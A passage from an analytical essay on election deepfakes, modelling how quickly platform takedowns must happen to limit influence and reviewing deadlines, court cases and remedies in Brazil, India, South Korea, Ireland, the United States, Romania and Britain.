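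A later German experiment suggests that falsely dismissing real footage as fake now works against video as well. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 182 people, mostly students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

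This doesn't contradict the American results as much as it appears to, because Schiff and colleagues compared lying about a video with saying nothing, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk. Without a group in which the politician stayed silent, nobody can tell how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis suggests that the apology mattered more, since only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference came from viewers' greater belief that the video was fake. Repeating the experiment with a silent politician would show whether lying helps, and would need only about a hundred more participants.

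Fact-checks offer some protection here. In one experiment by Schiff and colleagues, participants who read the politician's lie and then a fact-check rejecting it supported him no more than the control group did. But the lie had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that test, so the fact-check had little to undo.

Labels might also help through the implied truth effect. If people assume that the platform labels the fakes it finds, a politician who calls a genuine video a deepfake has to explain why it has no label. But the same assumption would make it harder for Marsh to discredit a deepfake of her that the platform had missed.

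## How fast removal must be

A takedown only prevents further exposure. Peter heard the fake recording of Helen Marsh on Friday. If the platform deletes it on Saturday, nobody tells him that it was fake, and he may never learn that it has gone. If the platform had left it up with a label, he might have seen the label when he went back to it. The effect of a takedown therefore depends on how many people have yet to see the fake when the platform removes it.

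### How quickly a fake finds its audience

A post usually gets most of its views early, and the half-life is the time it takes to get half of all the views it will ever have. If views tail off steadily, half of the remaining views come in the next half-life, and so on. With a half-life of h hours,

share of eventual views reached after t hours = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

If h, the half-life of the views, is 6 hours, 29% of the views happen within the first 3 hours and more than 99.9% within 72 hours. If h is 24 hours, 8% happen within 3 hours and 87.5% within 72 hours.

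If a fake would move 1,000 votes when left up, and late viewers are as easy to sway as early ones, removing it after 3 hours prevents about 707 of those vote changes with the shorter half-life and 917 with the longer one. Removing it after 72 hours, the deadline California set for platforms in a 2024 law, prevents none with the shorter half-life and 125 with the longer one.

Measured half-lives of posts differ widely. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, put the median at about 80 minutes and found that about 95% of tweets had practically no new views after 24 hours. But a fake that reaches 200,000 voters is unusual. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on notes that users write under misleading posts, reports that the average note appears after 15 hours, by which time posts have typically reached 80% of their audience.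 That implies a half-life of about 6.5 hours.

Posts on Facebook seem to last longer. In the data for *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), the median item took about three days to collect 95% of its views, which implies a half-life of about 17 hours. Views fell over several days, with a daily cycle. YouTube videos last longer still. *Whose Advantage?* (2022), a study of videos on controversial topics, measures their half-life in days, and most were still gaining views when measurement stopped after four months.

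With these values, a removal that deletes every copy would save the following number of the 1,000 votes:

| Removal after | Typical tweet (h = 80 minutes) | Post on X that gets a note (h = 6.5 hours) | Facebook post (h = 17 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 210 | 726 | 885 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 278 | 613 |
| 24 hours | 0 | 77 | 376 |
| 72 hours | 0 | 0 | 53 |

The two longer half-lives are probably the better guide to a successful fake, though both are inferred from a single point on the curve. The Facebook figure also dates from 2020, and recommendation systems have changed since then.

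### How long platforms take

Removal is often far slower than any of these half-lives. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured delays using a European Union database in which platforms record each removal and the date of the original post (*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*). For content that platforms classed as illegal in 2024, they estimated an average delay of about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

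These figures are a poor guide to deepfakes. Platforms make more than 99% of their removals under their own terms, without classing the content as illegal, and most of the YouTube cases were copyright violations. The closest category to a fake scandal is defamation, where removal took an average of 5 days on TikTok and 36 on YouTube.

An average of 6 days also doesn't mean that every item stays up for 6 days. Truong and colleagues found that removals roughly follow a curve in which many items go quickly and a few last very long. For such a curve with average delay τ, the share of views that removal prevents is

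h ÷ (h + 0.69τ)

With τ = 144 hours and h = 17 hours, removal saves about 15% of the votes, or 146 of the 1,000. Removing every item after exactly 144 hours (6 days) would save only 3. Most of the benefit comes from the minority of fakes that a platform catches within hours.

Truong and colleagues also simulated the spread of posts through a network of about 10,000 accounts. An average removal delay of a day cut views by only about 60%, close to the 51% that the formula gives with h = 17 hours. An average delay below nine hours cut them by at least 95%, compared with at least 73% under the formula. The formula assumes that a post gets its views fastest at the start. In the simulation, posts had to pass from follower to follower, so early removal could stop one before it spread widely. The simulation left out platform recommendations to people who don't follow the author, which could make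 a fake spread faster.

Most of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the item. Platforms say they usually act within 24 hours of a report, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. A legal deadline that starts with the report can shorten only the delay after it.

### Fact-checks and crowd-written notes

Professional fact-checkers are no faster. The median fact-check of the 2022 midterm rumours took four days, and by then 79% of the posts had appeared. That implies a half-life of about 43 hours for a rumour, which is longer than a single post's because people kept starting new posts on the same rumour.

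On X, users propose Community Notes and other users rate them, and the public sees a note only if enough raters find it helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median first note came 10.4 hours after the post, and the rating took another 7.2 hours. Almost 88% of the notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, only 13.5% of the notes rated helpful appear before a post has reached half of its audience, and 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one publicly.

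A note that does appear clearly reduces a post's spread. The same review cites research in which posts got nearly 50% fewer reposts and over 30% fewer replies and quotes after a note appeared. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), notes prevented an average of 312 reposts on posts with a single video, about as many as on posts with a single picture. Notes slowed the growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. Early notes had a larger effect than late ones, and a late note may draw new attention to a post that had stopped spreading.

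Suppose a note halves views as well as reposts. A note that appears after 15 hours, with 20% of the audience still to come, then prevents 10% of the eventual views and saves 100 of the 1,000 votes. The average saving across all posts with a proposed note, including the 91% that never get one, is 9 votes. This average somewhat understates the system's performance, because some of those posts weren't misleading and didn't need a note. It also leaves out the benefit to people who read the note.

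*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes make users more likely to delete their misleading posts but can also bring those users more likes and followers. Neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of posts that receive notes. Doing so would be an obvious way to make notes more effective, but it would also give people a reason to game the ratings.

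### Copies, private chats and the last evening

The table's figures apply only if removal deletes every copy, but anyone who saved the file can post it again, and the delay before removal starts over with each new post. Suppose a fake gets half its audience from a Facebook post and half from copies on X. If Meta removes the post after 12 hours and X leaves the copies up, the takedown saves about 307 votes instead of 613.

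Synthetic media is harder to deal with in private messages, because moderators may never see a recording forwarded to family groups, and nobody can estimate its half-life without a public view count. In the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), an official of South Korea's National Election Commission said such content is difficult to identify in group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, requires private messaging services, among others, to file plans for reducing election risks under its *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026).

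A fake that appears on the evening before the vote has less time to influence the result, because views after the polls close cannot change a vote. Suppose it appears at 6 p.m. and the polls close at 10 p.m. the next day. With a half-life of 17 hours, it reaches 68% of its potential audience before the polls close and moves 681 votes instead of 1,000. A takedown at 6 a.m. would prevent 294 of those shifts. The actual damage would be smaller, since many people sleep at night and vote in the morning.

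A fake released three days before the last evening of a campaign may do more damage than one released that evening. The earlier fake reaches nearly its whole audience, but some of its effect fades before people vote, and the candidate has time to reply. Which timing does more damage depends on how fast the effect fades, and experiments have measured that only roughly.

### The deadlines in Brazil, India and South Korea

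In 2026, governments and election authorities in these countries tried different ways to speed up removal. Throughout the campaign, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) bans deepfakes that favour or harm a candidate, even when the person shown has agreed. The ban covers synthetic audio or video of a living, dead or fictional person (Correio Braziliense, 2026). For the October general election, the court unanimously approved a stricter rule around polling day (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI-made content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The TSE's text requires "immediate" removal, by the platform itself or by court order. TSE justice Dias Toffoli called the period a "technological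 silence" (TSE, *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais*, 2026).

Brazil's 72 hours are a period of prohibition, while California's were a deadline for platforms to respond. With a half-life of 17 hours, a fake posted at the start of the Brazilian period would reach 95% of its audience by the end of voting, so the rule covers most of the time when a quick removal matters. It also simplifies moderation, because a moderator only has to judge whether a clip is new, AI-made and shows a candidate, not whether it deceives anyone. The drawback is that harmless or openly satirical clips are removed too.

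India's takedown deadline applies all year. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful AI content after a takedown notice, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). The three hours start when a competent authority or a court flags the item, according to Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026).

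The change helps more when officials issue notices quickly. If they need 12 hours to find a fake and issue a notice, the platform removes it after 15 hours under the new rule and after 48 under the old one. With a 17-hour half-life, the new rule saves 543 of the 1,000 votes and the old one saves 141. If officials needed only 2 hours, the new rule would save 816. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), the amendments also require platforms to look for such content themselves, which could shorten the wait before any notice.

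South Korea bans producing, editing or distributing realistic AI-made campaign material in the 90 days before an election. At other times, such material only needs a label. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, legislators first leaned towards allowing AI content with labels, but changed their minds after one of them, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. They took the 90 days from an older rule about politicians' reports on their own work. The election commission has to find the posts and request their deletion, and since December 2025 it has had a team of 440 people to deal with false information.

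### Compliance and wrongful removal

South Korea has the most detailed figures on compliance. Its election commission requested the deletion of 388 deepfakes in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. A week before the June 2026 local elections, it had already made 10,319 requests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. Police investigated 87 people for deepfake electioneering in the local elections and referred 26 to prosecutors, according to 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*.

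Illegal election posts from 2022 to 2025 took an average of 3.5 days to delete on domestic platforms and 13.6 days on foreign ones, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. More than 11,000 posts were still online after the election commission had asked for their removal, three-quarters of them on Facebook and Instagram. Only about 4% of the violations were deepfakes. Most of the rest broke rules on publishing opinion polls, which platforms may treat as less urgent. Still, a fake that stays up for 3.5 days has reached 97% of its audience even with a half-life of 17 hours.

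Despite Brazil's ban, the Liberal Party, one of the country's major parties, used its 25 July convention to show an AI video of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, endorsing his son Flávio for president, according to Correio Braziliense. Taking the video down would have achieved little in this case, because supporters in the hall had already seen it.

Short deadlines also lead to mistakes. A platform that can be fined for leaving an item up but not for deleting it has good reason to delete whatever looks doubtful. Truong and colleagues recount that France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with a 24-hour deadline partly because platforms could not wait for a judge to decide whether content was illegal. SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* (2026) raises similar concerns about India's three-hour deadline.

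A Korean case shows how long it can take to correct a mistake. On 13 April 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, a regional election commission told the operator of a women's online forum to delete three posts, under a rule against insulting people for their sex or region in connection with a candidate. One complained that a news report had singled out two women among many candidates with criminal records. The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) ruled in December 2025, more than five and a half years later, that none of the three posts broke the rule. The posts involved no AI, but it could take just as long to correct a moderator's mistake in treating a genuine video as a deepfake.

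The published totals for deepfake requests don't show how many were mistaken. An official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the commission often hears complaints from people who had posted simply to support a politician. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, has tried to keep removals narrow. In an August 2026 decision, it ordered the removal of one post and banned republishing it without the required AI notice. To protect political criticism, it refused for the time being to order automatic blocking or general removal, though this makes copies harder to stop.

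Truong and colleagues suggest deleting only obvious cases at once and reducing the visibility of doubtful ones during the review. With a 17-hour half-life, cutting a fake's remaining views by 80% after 3 hours saves 708 of the 1,000 votes, nearly twice as many as removing it completely after 24 hours. If the video proves genuine, the platform can restore its reach, though on the day before an election even a few lost hours could matter.

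### The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly

Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025 tested removal under fairly good conditions. On the Tuesday evening before Friday's vote, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, an AI version of a well-known newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed this, and a fake correspondent said the election was cancelled and her rival Heather Humphreys would automatically become president.

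The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Meta then removed the account for impersonation, but a copy remained visible on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission and asked people to report the video instead of sharing it. The commission could not legally force either company to remove anything because the relevant part of Ireland's electoral law was not yet in force.

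It is unclear why removal took so long. RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports that Art O'Leary, the head of the commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught the video "within minutes". The commission says it alerted the platforms immediately. If so, nearly all of the 12 hours passed after the report, whereas most of the delay usually comes before it. The Irish Times, however, says Meta acted after the *Irish Independent* contacted it. Earlier fakes from the same account had stayed up for days, according to The Irish Post, although Meta says it typically removes deepfakes within seconds.

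The model gives a rough estimate of how many views the removal prevented. If the half-life was 17 hours, the video received 39% of its eventual views in its 12 hours online, so Meta prevented about 47,000 more on Facebook. If the half-life was 6.5 hours, Meta prevented about 12,000. Removal after 3 hours would have limited the video to roughly 10,000 views instead of 30,000. The video circulated overnight, when few people were watching, so removing it by morning may have prevented more views than the model estimates.

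Platforms did less about other false content in the same election. Researchers at the Irish branch of the European Digital Media Observatory flagged 85 items to platforms as electoral disinformation through a priority channel. FuJo's *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted* (2026) says that platforms acted on only 13 of them. TikTok responded fastest, after 6 hours on average, while many items on other platforms stayed up for days. Platforms may have disagreed with some of the reports, but the researchers also describe unexplained inconsistencies in how platforms applied their own rules. Few of the items are likely to have had the advantages of the Connolly video, which was about the favourite, contained a claim that anyone could check, and drew a national newspaper's attention.

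Connolly won by 489,156 votes. Even if every Facebook view had come from a different supporter who then stayed at home, she would have won by about 459,000, so the speed of the removal did not affect the result. In an election as close as Florida's in 2000, which was decided by 537 votes, the 20,000 extra views between the third and twelfth hours could have changed the winner if a net 3% of those viewers had stayed at home.

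## Do courts act in time, and can an election be rerun?

A platform can delete a fake within hours, but a legal case usually takes weeks or months. The best-documented American complaints about deepfakes of candidates were still undecided when people voted. Judges have moved faster to stop states from enforcing their deepfake laws. Courts in Romania and Britain have cancelled election results, the only remedy that lets people vote again.

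### Cathy Kipp's complaint

In the 60 days before a primary and the 90 days before a general election, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) prohibits anyone from knowingly or recklessly distributing a deepfake of a candidate to the candidate's voters without a disclosure. The law sets the disclosure's wording and requires its letters to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. It exempts satire and parody.

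In June 2026 the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted a 45-second video about Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator. In it, an AI version of Kipp works at a supermarket till and refuses to give a customer change because the management is keeping it to fund education. The video targeted Proposition NN, a ballot measure to let the state keep tax revenue it would otherwise have to refund. Kipp had sponsored the bill that put the measure on the ballot. According to CBS News Colorado's *Colorado state lawmaker files complaint over a deepfake video*, the institute was responding to remarks she made in the Senate in April. For about three seconds, small text on the screen read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

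Kipp, who was running for re-election, complained to the secretary of state on 5 August, 90 days before the vote. *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it was the first such complaint to fall within the period the law covers. On 19 August the office decided to investigate, with a deadline of 18 September. The video was still online on 24 August. In September the office's Elections Division sided with Kipp on the disclaimer, and the case went to a hearing officer, Macon Cowles. Voters approved Proposition NN on 3 November. On 25 November *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (Focal News, 2026) reported that Cowles had dismissed the complaint and that Kipp cannot refile it. By then 112 days had passed since she filed it, and 22 since the vote.

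Cowles agreed that the disclaimer was too small and too brief. But the video didn't need one because the law exempts satire and parody. The law defines neither word, so he had to decide what they cover. The Elections Division argued that the video was political advocacy and did not mock anything specific that Kipp had said or done. The institute's lawyer replied that no reasonable person would think the scene was real. Kipp, then in the state House, had been one of the sponsors of the 2024 law, which included the exemption.

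The exemption protects a lot of legitimate mockery, but it also slows the process. An official can check the size of a caption in a minute, while deciding whether a video is satire takes a hearing with lawyers on both sides. The hearing seems to have taken up most of the time in this case. If Cowles had ruled within two weeks of the investigators' deadline, the decision would have come in early October, before Colorado mailed its ballots.

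A quicker ruling would only have cleared the institute sooner, so the delay didn't deprive Kipp of a victory. But a candidate with a valid complaint could have waited just as long, and the case moved quickly by this office's standards. The Denver Gazette's *Bennet campaign finance case delayed again as Colorado Elections Division amends complaint* (2026) describes a spending complaint filed in September 2025 against Senator Michael Bennet, then running for governor. The investigation began more than six months later, and the hearing was postponed until after the June primary. Two more deepfake complaints were still awaiting review when the Kipp ruling became public.

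Colorado offers a faster route. A candidate can ask a district court for an injunction, an order to stop distributing the fake, and the court must hear the request "at the earliest practical time". The candidate has to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The injunction would bind only the people who posted the fake, because the law doesn't apply to platforms that carry other people's posts.

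### Lawyers' letters, a criminal complaint and a robocall

Most candidates start with something cheaper than a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's letter. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, wrote to her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, on 30 September 2026, 34 days before the vote. *Cooke calls Van Orden's AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action* (Epperson, 2026) reports that he had posted several AI videos using her face and voice, which she called defamatory. The letter singled out an August post in which a fake Cooke says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". The letter couldn't force Van Orden to do anything, and he responded with the video of the duck.

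Suing him for defamation would have been slow and not easy to win. An American politician has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is usually the hard part, but it is easier with a deepfake because its maker knows that the politician never said the words. The harder part with a video like this one would be showing that viewers could take it as a statement of fact. A candidate who confesses to loving corruption sounds like a joke, but the experiments on implausible deepfakes suggest that such a joke can still hurt her.

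In September, the Texas Democrat Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, whose campaign had run AI ads showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". According to Walker, Goodwin argues that the state's 30-day ban should count back from the start of early voting rather than election day, so that it begins about two weeks sooner. This is a sensible reading of the ban's purpose, since a fake that appears before early voting can affect every vote. The campaign removed the ads, which a spokesperson called "obvious parody". The complaint may have prompted the removal, or the ads may have finished their run.

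The case of the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire went furthest through the legal system, and it took nearly 17 months even though investigators found the culprit quickly. People received the calls on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary. In February, Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted he was behind them. On 23 May the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, proposed a $6 million fine, and New Hampshire announced criminal charges. The FCC confirmed the fine on 26 September, eight months after the vote. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it.

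The fine survived where the prosecution failed partly because it depended on much simpler facts. The calls displayed the phone number of a former state party chair, and faking a caller's number to deceive is illegal whatever the message. The FCC didn't have to prove that anyone stayed home. It also fined Kramer under a rule about how people make calls, which is much easier to defend in an American court than a rule about what they may say.

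### Why American courts block the laws first

The First Amendment protects many lies. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) traces this protection for false political speech to *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which involved a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime and refused to treat falsehood in general as unprotected. Some harmful falsehoods, such as fraud and defamation, are exceptions. Otherwise, a law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and to choose the least restrictive way of acting on it.

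California's AB 2839 banned the distribution of materially deceptive content about candidates around elections. The governor signed it on 17 September 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued at once. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law on 2 October, 15 days after it took effect. He wrote that fear of manipulated media may be justified but does not let legislators "bulldoze over the longstanding tradition of critique, parody, and satire", as quoted in *Federal judge rules deepfakes are protected under First Amendment* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

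The final judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta* came at the end of August 2025. Mendez held that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, that the fraud exception did not cover it, and that it was too vague. California had argued that damaging fakes now take little effort to make, giving the example of a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe, made "in a few clicks" (Washington Times, 2025). Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason for the law, but ruled against the state because it could have used less restrictive means.

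When he blocked the law in 2024, Mendez had named some of those means, including defamation lawsuits and, above all, more speech in reply. Whether a reply is enough depends partly on the empirical question on which Dan and Hameleers's team disagree. Colorado's legislature took the opposite view from Mendez, declaring in its own law that a deepfake may leave a voter's opinion "irreparably tainted". Neither view fits the evidence very well, because much of the damage can fade within days, but few of the people who see a fake ever see the reply.

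AB 2655, the companion law, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a user's report. Mendez ruled against it on 5 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He found that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, according to the Daily Signal's *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*. Under that 1996 federal law, which overrides state law, a platform is generally not liable as the publisher of what its users post. Mendez therefore did not rule on the free speech question. If other courts agree with him, no American state can set a removal deadline like India's three hours unless Congress changes Section 230. Colorado avoided the conflict by exempting platforms, so its law doesn't cover the companies best placed to remove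 a fake quickly.

Legislators had hoped that disclosure rules would fare better than bans because they leave the content online, but in 2026 two such laws ran into trouble. Hawaii's Act 191 allowed political deepfakes only with a disclaimer in letters as large as any other text and a reference to the original source of any altered footage. It applied in every election year from the first working day of February until the general election, which in 2026 would have meant nine months. Offenders faced criminal penalties and private lawsuits. At the end of January, just before the 2026 period was due to begin, a federal judge held that the law restricted speech by its content and fitted none of the exceptions, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), said legislators had turned down requests to exempt parody and satire.

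Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content. It exempts satire, but Judge Susan Watters still found it likely to be unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). On 16 September 2026, 48 days before the vote, she barred the state from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and the political committee whose ads he coordinates. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that complaints from the primary had given them good reason to fear enforcement. The order covers only Bartel and the committee, but Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, expected voters to see more AI ads as a result.

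Montana's election regulator eventually agreed that Bartel's mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints against them, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which also represents Bartel and presents the outcome as a victory. An exemption for satire may still not reassure people, because they have to publish first and then wait for an official to agree that it applies. The satirical website Babylon Bee raises a similar worry in its complaint challenging New Mexico's law, which Alliance Defending Freedom (2026) published in August. New Mexico's ethics commission can open investigations itself, ask a court for subpoenas, impose fines and sue to prevent a violation. In Vermont, a federal judge blocked the attorney general's investigation of a satirical AI video about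 a Democratic candidate, according to Charles (2026), *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate*, in Townhall, a conservative site.

Courts can suspend a law in two weeks but may need four months to deal with a video, because American judges are reluctant to restrict speech before trial. They treat even a brief loss of free speech as an irreparable injury, which helps someone who fears prosecution for speaking get a preliminary injunction. For the same reason, they hardly ever order a video taken down at a candidate's request before deciding whether it is illegal.

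In December 2025, however, Judge Laura Provinzino held that X lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute, to use Section 230 against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. X's free-speech claim was still pending then, but on hold, according to FindLaw. In March 2026 the Liberty Justice Center (2026), an advocacy group, urged the federal appeals court for the region to have all its judges rehear Kohls's challenge to the same ban. The rulings in California, Hawaii and Montana come from trial courts and don't bind judges elsewhere. Most of the 31 states with rules on political deepfakes can still enforce them, but a campaign with a good lawyer has reason to think it could get them suspended.

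### Whether late penalties deter the next fake

A fine imposed after the election can't help the candidate who lost, but it might protect later candidates if it is large enough and the maker is likely enough to have to pay it. Colorado's minimum is $100 per violation for an unpaid post and 10% of the spending for a paid one. The 220 AI ads that Wesleyan's researchers had counted across the country by mid-October cost about $620,000 each on average. For an undisclosed deepfake with that budget, the minimum penalty would be $62,000. If one offender in four ended up paying, the expected cost would be about $15,500, or 2.5% of the budget. A campaign that thought the ad was working would probably accept that. A hearing officer can set a higher penalty to deter others, but the maker may doubt that this will happen, especially when the likely defence is parody.

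Kramer's fine was much larger. He said the stunt had cost him about $500, and the fine was 12,000 times that. A penalty like that should deter any consultant who has a business to lose, but it will do little to deter an anonymous account, a foreign intelligence service, or a campaign committee that plans to close down after polling day.

Companies that carry the fakes are easier to deter, because they will still be in business at the next election. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the Biden calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million and to check its callers' identities more carefully. In the United States, Section 230 makes it hard to put the same pressure on social media companies.

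The figures from abroad aren't encouraging, but are hard to interpret. South Korea enforces a criminal ban, yet its election commission requested almost as many deletions before the 2026 local elections as in the 2025 presidential election. Local elections have many more candidates, and AI tools had improved in the meantime, so the ban may still have prevented a good deal.

Researchers could test deterrence more directly in the United States, where only some states have disclosure laws. They could use Wesleyan's records to check whether campaigns in those states use fewer deepfakes, or label more of them, than campaigns in similarly competitive races elsewhere. The comparison would be imperfect because legislators may have passed the laws where they already expected trouble, but it would be better evidence than anything now available.

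### Romania's cancelled election

Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, came first with 22.9% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a centrist, qualified for the runoff in second place with 19.2%, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. The constitutional court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president published intelligence documents about the campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in its last two weeks, and one user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, although he had declared no campaign spending. The court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the runoff and after Romanians abroad had started voting.

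Romania's Constitutional Court mentioned undisclosed uses of AI, but the case was about alleged covert campaigning and hidden money, not deepfakes. The case is still relevant to deepfakes because the court had to decide what to do when voters may have chosen under improper influence. Romanian election law allows annulment when fraud could change who wins or which candidates reach the runoff, and it requires requests within three days of the vote. Instead of using that provision, the court annulled the election on its own initiative, under its constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections are conducted properly. It found that violations throughout the campaign had distorted the vote and denied the candidates equal opportunities.

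Romania's Constitutional Court did not estimate how many votes the covert campaign had moved. Based on the official results, Georgescu would have missed the runoff with about 351,000 fewer votes, a sixth of his total, if those voters had stayed at home, or about 234,000 fewer if they had split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu. His rise in the polls was steep enough to make shifts of this size believable, but many people found him on TikTok without the covert campaign's help, and nobody has separated them from the voters it won over.

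Second place is different, because Lasconi beat Ciolacu by only 2,740 votes. If the covert campaign took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed who reached the runoff. This makes the court's decision easier to defend under the Venice Commission's condition that irregularities may have affected the outcome. But that condition is easy to meet in a close race, where almost any serious breach of the rules could have moved a few thousand votes.

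The Venice Commission warned that a court should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone, because the public can't check it. This was a weakness in Romania, where the published documents were summaries and Georgescu had no proper chance to contest them before the ruling. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race, had paid for one of the online campaigns that helped him. The party denied that it had meant to help him.

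The strongest objection was that the judges had thrown out more than nine million votes, four days after declaring the same result valid. Lasconi also condemned the ruling, although she was one of the two candidates left in the race. Defenders of the ruling could answer that a vote shaped by secret money doesn't express what voters want either. This is more persuasive when a court can show how much the money affected the vote.

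Romanians voted again on 4 May 2025, 161 days after the first vote. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41.0% in the first round, compared with the 36.8% he and Georgescu had won together in November. Lasconi fell to 2.7%. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who had not stood in 2024, beat Simion in the runoff on 18 May with 53.6%. Neither original finalist reached the new runoff, so the rerun did not restore the choice voters had lost in December.

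### Phil Woolas and the 103 votes

British law offers a much narrower remedy. Under section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, it is an illegal practice to make a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the election. People can defend themselves by showing that they believed the statement on reasonable grounds. If an election court finds that the winner or the winner's agent broke this rule, the election is void.

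In the general election of 6 May 2010, Phil Woolas, a Labour minister, kept his seat in Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes. His leaflets had claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, was courting the support of Muslim extremists and had refused to condemn their threats against Woolas. Watkins brought an election petition, a lawsuit that asks a special court to review the result. On 5 November two judges, applying the criminal standard of proof, found that Woolas had made the statements without believing them to be true. They declared the election void and barred him from the House of Commons for three years.

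Because the offence was a candidate's own dishonesty, the court needed proof of Woolas's state of mind, which emails and witnesses could provide. Watkins did not have to prove that the leaflets had changed any votes, which were cast in secret. The leaflets could quite possibly have changed the outcome, since only 52 people, about 0.1% of those who voted, would have had to switch from Woolas to Watkins to reverse it, but the judges never had to decide whether they had.

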